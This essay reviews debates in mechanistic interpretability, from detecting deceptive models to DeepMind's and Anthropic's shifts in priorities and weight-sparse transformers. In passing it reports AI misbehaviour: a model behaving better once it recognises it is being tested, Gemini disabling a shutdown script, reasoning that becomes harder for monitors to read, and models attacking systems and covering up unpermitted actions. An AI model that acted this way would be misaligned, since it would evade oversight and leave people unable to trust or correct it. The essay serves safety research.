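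The claim in the essay's subtitle, that the field "has failed to provide insight into AI behavior", is too strong. Steering experiments have shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme and work backwards from a user's answer, and reading its output would not have established either. The essay also cites DeepMind's change of course in March 2025. One version calls this a retreat from mechanistic interpretability in general, but the AI Frontiers version says, more accurately, that the researchers were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders.

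### Whether interpretability can rule out deception

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team and co-wrote the 2021 paper on two-layer models, argued in 2025 that interpretability alone will not reliably find deceptive AI. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him that year, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. Nanda said that networks had turned out to be too messy for researchers to understand well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

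His argument depends on the difference between finding a problem and ruling one out. If an investigation finds signs of a deceptive plan, developers have something to check. If it finds nothing, this is reassuring only if the method would probably have found a plan that was there. With p for the prior probability that the model is deceptive and d for the method's detection rate, and assuming no false alarms:

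P(deceptive | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. If a method that detects 99% of deceptive models finds no deception in it, that chance falls to about 0.1%. If the method detects only 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 7%. Nobody knows the detection rate for frontier models, because nobody has a collection of them known to be deceptive in the relevant way.

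Nanda still sees value in looking inside models, because interpretability can add to other safeguards, especially if it fails in different cases than they do. His team is also more interested in explaining particular incidents than in certifying a model as safe. If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, for example, investigators want to know whether it was scheming or confused. They can answer this with evidence about the one event, without showing that the model has no bad intentions elsewhere.

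### Google DeepMind's change of aim

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. They were disappointed by how little progress they and others had made towards it. They also listed obstacles that showed no sign of going away:

- Features may be spread over several layers.
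- Sparse autoencoders and similar networks still have substantial reconstruction errors.
- Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret.
- Agents sample tokens, use tools and act over many turns, so their behaviour no longer comes from a single forward pass.

The team now starts with a problem that matters for safety and chooses a proxy task, a version of the problem that can be measured on a current model. It tries the simplest methods first. This approach partly reflects its experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to improve the trade-off between their sparsity and their reconstruction error, but couldn't tell how useful an autoencoder with a given error would be. It learned much more from tests on practical tasks, such as the comparison with probes.

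Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team there subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team fixed a broken test without knowing much about the mechanism. They still had to check that steering had caused the misbehaviour by reducing test awareness and not in some other way, which Nanda and colleagues consider the hard part of such work.

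In another case, DeepMind's researchers did not need to look inside the model to explain its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and its instructions warned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so looking for a "self-preservation" circuit would have been a mistake.

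The new approach still allows basic science. Researchers can follow their curiosity in a realistic setting, ideally for about two weeks, and must then find an objective test of what they think they have learned. The test can measure understanding, as in the auditing game where teams looked for a model's hidden goal. Nanda and colleagues still value sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for. They hold projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because researchers can too easily spend months on quirks that larger models don't share.

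### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. The team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

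One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's output may become less effective at catching problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The DeepMind team's success with Gemini depended on readable reasoning, so the same method could fail on later models. He therefore wants better monitors that use the activations directly.

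He also points out that Claude and other systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such incidents, investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation influenced it. Reading the model's activations can suggest an answer, and steering can test it.

The team still does basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, though not only at the level of circuits. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey had always relied more on curiosity than they recommend. His team would explore an odd behaviour with whatever tools were available and use an objective task mainly to confirm its findings. The work on test awareness began this way, when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in ordinary use.

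### What small circuits supply

A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that this way of choosing projects will crowd out understanding. Interpretability methods take extra work, but researchers would compare their results with those of methods that never look inside the model. The projects with the best scores would survive, whether or not they explained anything. The critique gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the verbaliser can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

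Studying small circuits has contributed methods and vocabulary that a score on a practical task would not have measured at the time. Attribution graphs build on the analysis of two-layer models, and researchers recognised the heads that copy line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku because they already knew what an induction head does. Neither contribution depends on a small circuit explaining a large model's behaviour.

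Small models also give researchers a standard for testing explanations. Redwood Research could test the simple account of induction precisely enough to measure how much it left out. Researchers have no complete account of a production model to compare with, so an explanation with the same faults might look convincing there.

These benefits justify some work on small models, but they don't show how much. Olsson and colleagues' argument from continuity would have justified more, because it implied that mechanisms in small models carry over to large ones. Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot learning results weakened that argument, and the DeepMind team's higher standard for toy models is a reasonable response to such cases.

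### Weight-sparse transformers

Most circuit research starts with a finished model and tries to untangle it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models at OpenAI to be less tangled in the first place. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept only the k entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix:

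W_ij ← W_ij if |W_ij| is among the k largest in the matrix, otherwise 0

They reduced k gradually, since a network that is very sparse from the start is hard to train. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The models learned to predict Python code, which provides many small tasks with definite answers.

For each task, the researchers removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the model's performance above a set level. They did the same with ordinary, dense models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Ablating only a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

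One circuit decides whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. Python requires the closing mark to match the opening one, which may be many tokens back. The circuit has two steps:

1. In the first layer, two MLP neurons read the token embeddings. One responds to a quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
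2. In a later layer, one attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

If c_j is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for any other token, the head's output is:

Σ_j a_j · c_j

Suppose the match score is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention, and the output is about +0.95 or −0.95. The output's sign determines which mark the model writes.

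This explanation covers both which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them, unlike an attribution graph with frozen attention. However, the task is even simpler than induction, because the head attends to a fixed kind of token and doesn't need to match it with the current one.

A sparse model needs about 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense matrices. At that rate, a sparse replacement for a model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Nanda and colleagues saw no signs that the compute required would fall enough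 to make such techniques practical for frontier models.

Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which are maps between the two models' activations at each layer. With h_ℓ for the dense model's state and s_ℓ for the sparse model's, the bridges aim for:

s_ℓ ≈ h_ℓ · E_ℓ

h_ℓ ≈ s_ℓ · D_ℓ

Training also requires that a run can switch between the models at any layer and still predict the next token well. If this works, researchers could change a circuit they find in the sparse model and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense one. But the bridges match the models' states only between layers. The two models could compute those states differently, so an explanation of the sparse model would still need testing in the dense one.

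A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked at single weights. A circuit explains what a weight does on one kind of text, but the same weight may contribute to many circuits and do something different in each. The researchers tested OpenAI's sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense Pythia-70M. They found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

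The researchers add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most of a sparse model's weights have an explanation. That figure means little by itself, because if 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% of them could count as explained without anyone understanding a single connection. The result for nonzero weights is more informative, but it doesn't show how the weights combine to produce a behaviour. The researchers see sparse models as a place to develop methods that might work on dense models once someone finds the right units to study in them.

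### Whether ordinary networks are already readable

Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks dense networks don't need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped produce. The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

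He calls the usual pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had several unrelated functions.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative direction) have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He could not yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%, which would be about four to eight neurons in a circuit of 200. He also thinks larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and that each explanation makes neighbouring ones easier to find. If so, understanding a whole network might be easier than isolating a vague concept such as deception.

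If he is right, several of the obstacles on DeepMind's list are less serious than they seemed, and Gao and colleagues' sparse training solves a problem that large models mostly don't have. But he acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), points out that this figure isn't comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project had found interpretable in 2023. He also writes that some OpenAI employees called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while interpretability researchers, reportedly including Gao, thought it was fine.

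Even with an accurate label for every neuron, researchers would still have to show how the neurons interact before they could describe a circuit. A label based on the text that activates a neuron also may not predict the neuron's effect, as happened with Anthropic's two features for "green". Cammarata himself calls it highly speculative that studying neurons and their connections directly might be most of what the field needs.

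### Facts and priorities

Researchers could settle some of this dispute by testing whether complex behaviours have compact circuits, whether others get similar estimates when they repeat Cammarata's audits, and whether sparse training can be made to use less compute. Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to revise their view if someone fully explained a case of strategic deception in a large model. If well-labelled neurons kept failing to predict what a model does, Cammarata would have to revise his.

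Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose two researchers both think that complete reverse-engineering has a 10% chance of succeeding within 20 years. One sees little point in trying because she expects dangerous AI in five years. The other thinks the attempt is well worth making because nothing less will make advanced AI safe. Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, and they give extra weight to the possibility that AI will match general human abilities within two to five years.

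In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that considering only plans that would work within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them under that restriction. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't refute this, because people forget the open-ended projects that failed.

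Nanda and colleagues' claim is about where one more researcher would do the most good. They call reverse-engineering one bet among several and don't ask everyone to stop. A few groups could keep studying small circuits under this view, but Nanda and colleagues want that work to be judged by its results on practical tasks too. Defenders of small-circuit research think an explanation can be worth having long before anyone finds a use for it.
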